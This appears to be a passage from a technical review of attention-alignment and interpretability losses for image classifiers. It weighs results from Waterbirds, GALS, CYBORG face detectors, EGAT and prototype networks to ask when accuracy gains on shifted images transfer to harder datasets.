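An ordinary network that uses both plumage and background might classify 95% of birds correctly in their usual habitat and 45% elsewhere. Suppose an attention-alignment loss stops it from using the background, and accuracy becomes 85% everywhere. The loss would then lower accuracy from 92.5% to 85% on a test set with 95% of the birds in their usual habitat, but raise it from 70% to 85% if only half the birds were in their usual habitat.

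More generally, suppose the loss costs c points where the clue works and gains g points where it fails. If the clue works on a share a of the images, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,g-a\,c$$

which is positive when a is below g/(g + c). In the example, c is 10 and g is 40, so the loss pays off when fewer than 80% of the birds are in their usual habitat. A researcher can estimate c and g from two small test sets. The value of a depends on where people will use the classifier.

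### Waterbirds and people

Waterbirds consists of CUB-200-2011 birds pasted onto land or water scenes, and the network only has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In one version, 95% of the training birds have a matching background, and in a harder version all of them do. In the test set, each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds.

*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* reports ten runs per setting for its text-prompted method, GALS. The average below weights the four combinations of bird and background equally, and the worst group is usually waterbirds on land.

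| Training | 95% matching, average | 95%, worst group | 100% matching, average | 100%, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.9 ± 0.5 | 73.1 ± 2.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 34.3 ± 7.3 |
| GALS | 89.1 ± 0.5 | 76.5 ± 2.4 | 79.7 ± 1.6 | 56.7 ± 3.9 |

The four gains are well outside the variation between runs. The least certain, 3.5 points for the worst group, is 3.3 standard errors. There is no separate figure for familiar images, but in the 95% version, the average of the three groups other than the worst rose from 91.6% to 93.2%. Two of those three groups show birds on matching backgrounds, so a large drop on familiar images is unlikely.

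The tuning favoured GALS because its validation images had balanced backgrounds even when the training images didn't, so networks that ignored the background scored higher in validation. Rao and colleagues didn't have this advantage, and they used boxes on only 1% of the training set (about 48 images). Their Energy loss still raised overall test accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%, averaged over four runs, and the L1 loss raised it to 69.5%. On the familiar images of VOC and COCO, the same losses usually lowered F1.

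GALS also shows the trade-off on ordinary photographs, in a task that labels people as men or women by their outward appearance. The training set has 10,565 men and 4,802 women, and the test set has 500 of each. With GALS, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 79.8% for men and rose from 66.8% to 74.2% for women. Overall accuracy on the balanced test set rose by 1.8 points.

If the test set had the same proportion of men as the training set (69%), GALS would have lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 78.1%. The formula above works for any two groups. Here c = 3.8 and g = 7.4, so GALS raises overall accuracy only when fewer than 66% of the people are men. All these percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 500, which suggests that they come from a single run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

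A mask can only remove clues that lie outside the object. For example, GALS could not stop an age-estimation network from relying on race, because age and race both show in the same face.

### Synthetic faces

In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) tested much larger shifts with networks trained to tell real faces from computer-generated ones. They showed 363 people pairs of faces, asked which was real or which was fake, and had them mark the regions that led to their answer. Their loss compares the average markings of the people who answered correctly with the network's class activation map (CAM), which takes only a forward pass to compute.

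Boyd and colleagues trained each network ten times per setting on just 1,821 faces, then tested it on 100,000 real faces and 100,000 faces from each of six generators. They describe all six generators as unseen in training, but StyleGAN2 had produced some of the training faces. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the six generators.

| Network | Ordinary training | With the human maps | Ordinary training, seven times the data |
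|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.515 | 0.647 | 0.600 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.544 | 0.622 | 0.588 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.581 | 0.709 | 0.567 |
| Xception | 0.703 | 0.744 | 0.580 |

The human maps helped in 21 of the 24 combinations of network and generator. The exceptions were Inception-v3, which tied on StarGANv2, ResNet-50, which did slightly worse on StarGANv2, and Xception, which fell from 0.740 to 0.725 on ProGAN. Xception had been the best network without the loss and gained the least from it. Adding more data instead worked less well and hurt Inception-v3 and Xception, perhaps because the extra faces came from the same sources and the networks learned those sources' quirks more thoroughly.

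Accuracy also improved on familiar kinds of images. Boyd and colleagues plot validation accuracy on 20,000 faces, with fakes from the same two sources as in training. ResNet-50 was more accurate with the human maps throughout training, and the other networks showed similar trends. With so few training images, the ordinary networks overfitted even the familiar sources, so the loss had room to improve accuracy on both familiar and harder images.

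Boyd and colleagues also tried automatic masks of the whole face instead of the human maps. These masks helped, but less than the human maps did. Part of the gain therefore comes from discouraging the network from using the background, and part from the details people noticed.

Even with the loss, most of these detectors perform poorly, and on StarGANv2 they are close to guessing. The faces are also aligned and cropped, so the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. The experiment therefore tests images from different sources, but not harder poses.

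### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies that test classifiers on distribution-shifted photographs have found smaller and less consistent gains. ALIGN, for example, beat ordinary training in only 14 of 24 comparisons.

Chen and colleagues (2026, unrelated to ProtoPNet) tested their method, EGAT, on both familiar and shifted images. EGAT aligns Grad-CAM maps with a mask, but it also trains on images altered to fool the network and requires the maps to stay stable when images are altered this way. On VLCS, it raised accuracy on familiar images by an average of 1.9 points over the four collections. On the wildlife cameras, it lowered accuracy at three of four locations, by 0.2 points on average.

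When Chen and colleagues trained on one VLCS collection and tested on another, EGAT beat ordinary training in 11 of 12 pairings, by an average of 4.4 points. Much of this gain comes from the three pairings with LabelMe as the test set, which improved by 10 to 12 points each. The other nine improved by 2.3 points on average.

It's unclear how much of the gain is due to the alignment loss. A comparison method that penalises large input gradients everywhere, with no mask, gained 2.1 points on the same 12 pairings. It also lowered familiar accuracy at one camera location from 79.1% to 45.6%, so the penalty's weight was probably far too high for those images. The comparison with two other saliency-based methods, DRE and SGDrop, is unreliable. For each, three results are identical to two decimals when the training and test collections are swapped, which looks like a copying error.

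The next table lists the changes for methods with results on both kinds of image. Jiao and colleagues used altered ImageNet pictures as the shifted images.

| Method and images | Familiar (points) | Shifted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues, ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.12 | +0.55 |
| Jiao and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | −0.30 | +0.33 |
| GALS, men and women, familiar figure estimated | −0.3 | +1.8 |
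| EGAT, VLCS | +1.9 | +4.4 |

In all four rows, the loss changed accuracy more favorably on shifted images than on familiar ones. In three of them, a paper that tested only on familiar images would have reported a small drop in accuracy and missed the gain on shifted images. However, four rows is a small sample, and researchers who measure accuracy on shifted images usually do so because they expect it to rise.

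There is less evidence for prototype networks. Janusz and colleagues report accuracy on bird photographs before and after adversarial changes outside the region that a prototype highlights. ProtoPNet fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, InfoDisent with a transformer from 83.7% to 67.2%, and ProtoQuant with ConvNeXt-Tiny from 87.9% to 86.2%. A prototype network can evidently depend on pixels that its explanation leaves out. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network, so it is unclear whether prototypes increase or reduce this dependence.

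### Which results should transfer

A result from a small benchmark is more likely to hold on other datasets if the loss's assumptions also hold for them. The table shows how this applies to the main kinds of result.

| Result on a small benchmark | What it depends on | Expectation on harder images |
|---|---|---|
| Class-average templates cost little accuracy on digits and clothes | One pose, and a bright object on a dark background | Should not transfer |
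| A mask restores accuracy after a planted clue fails | The clue lies outside the mask and fails in use | Should transfer where both are true |
| Human maps raise accuracy with few training images | Overfitting in the baseline | Gain should shrink as data grows |
| Consistency between views costs little accuracy | Flips and crops that keep the class the same | Assumption holds, but the cost varies by method |
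| ProtoPNet beats an ordinary VGG on birds | Shared body parts and a weak baseline head | Should not transfer |
| A prototype head nearly matches the baseline | Informative patch features in the backbone | More likely with strong modern backbones |

The second row covers the decoy tests of Ross and colleagues. Their gain of about 40 points probably won't carry over to real images, even where the principle does, because real backgrounds are rarely such perfect clues to the label in training or so useless at test time. Waterbirds gives a more realistic range. The gain in the worst group was 22 points when every training background matched the bird and 3.5 points when 5% did not.

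Human maps helped most on the 1,821 faces, where the ordinary networks had overfitted badly. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so there is less overfitting for a loss to prevent. We might therefore expect a smaller gain, but we can't tell from this whether accuracy would fall.

The cluster loss of prototype networks assumes that every picture of a class contains a patch like those in other pictures of the class. Photographs of sparrows nearly always show a wing or a head, but restaurants have no such common part, since one picture may show tables and another a shopfront. The loss would then push the features of unlike patches together, which could lower accuracy and would make the explanation harder to understand. Having ten prototypes per class allows for some of this variety.

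A researcher who can't train on ImageNet can test these assumptions one at a time on bird photographs. Removing the crop around the bird varies its position and scale, shrinking the bird makes the evidence smaller, pasting in a second species adds another object, and swapping the background shifts the distribution. The researcher also has to test the baseline on the changed images, because its accuracy will drop too, and only the difference between the two networks reflects the effect of the interpretability loss.

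The weight on the interpretability loss needs a new sweep on each harder dataset. Smaller objects fill fewer cells of the map, which changes the size of the interpretability loss, and having more classes changes the size of the cross-entropy loss. If accuracy falls on the new images with the old weight, the cause may be the weight rather than the interpretability loss itself.
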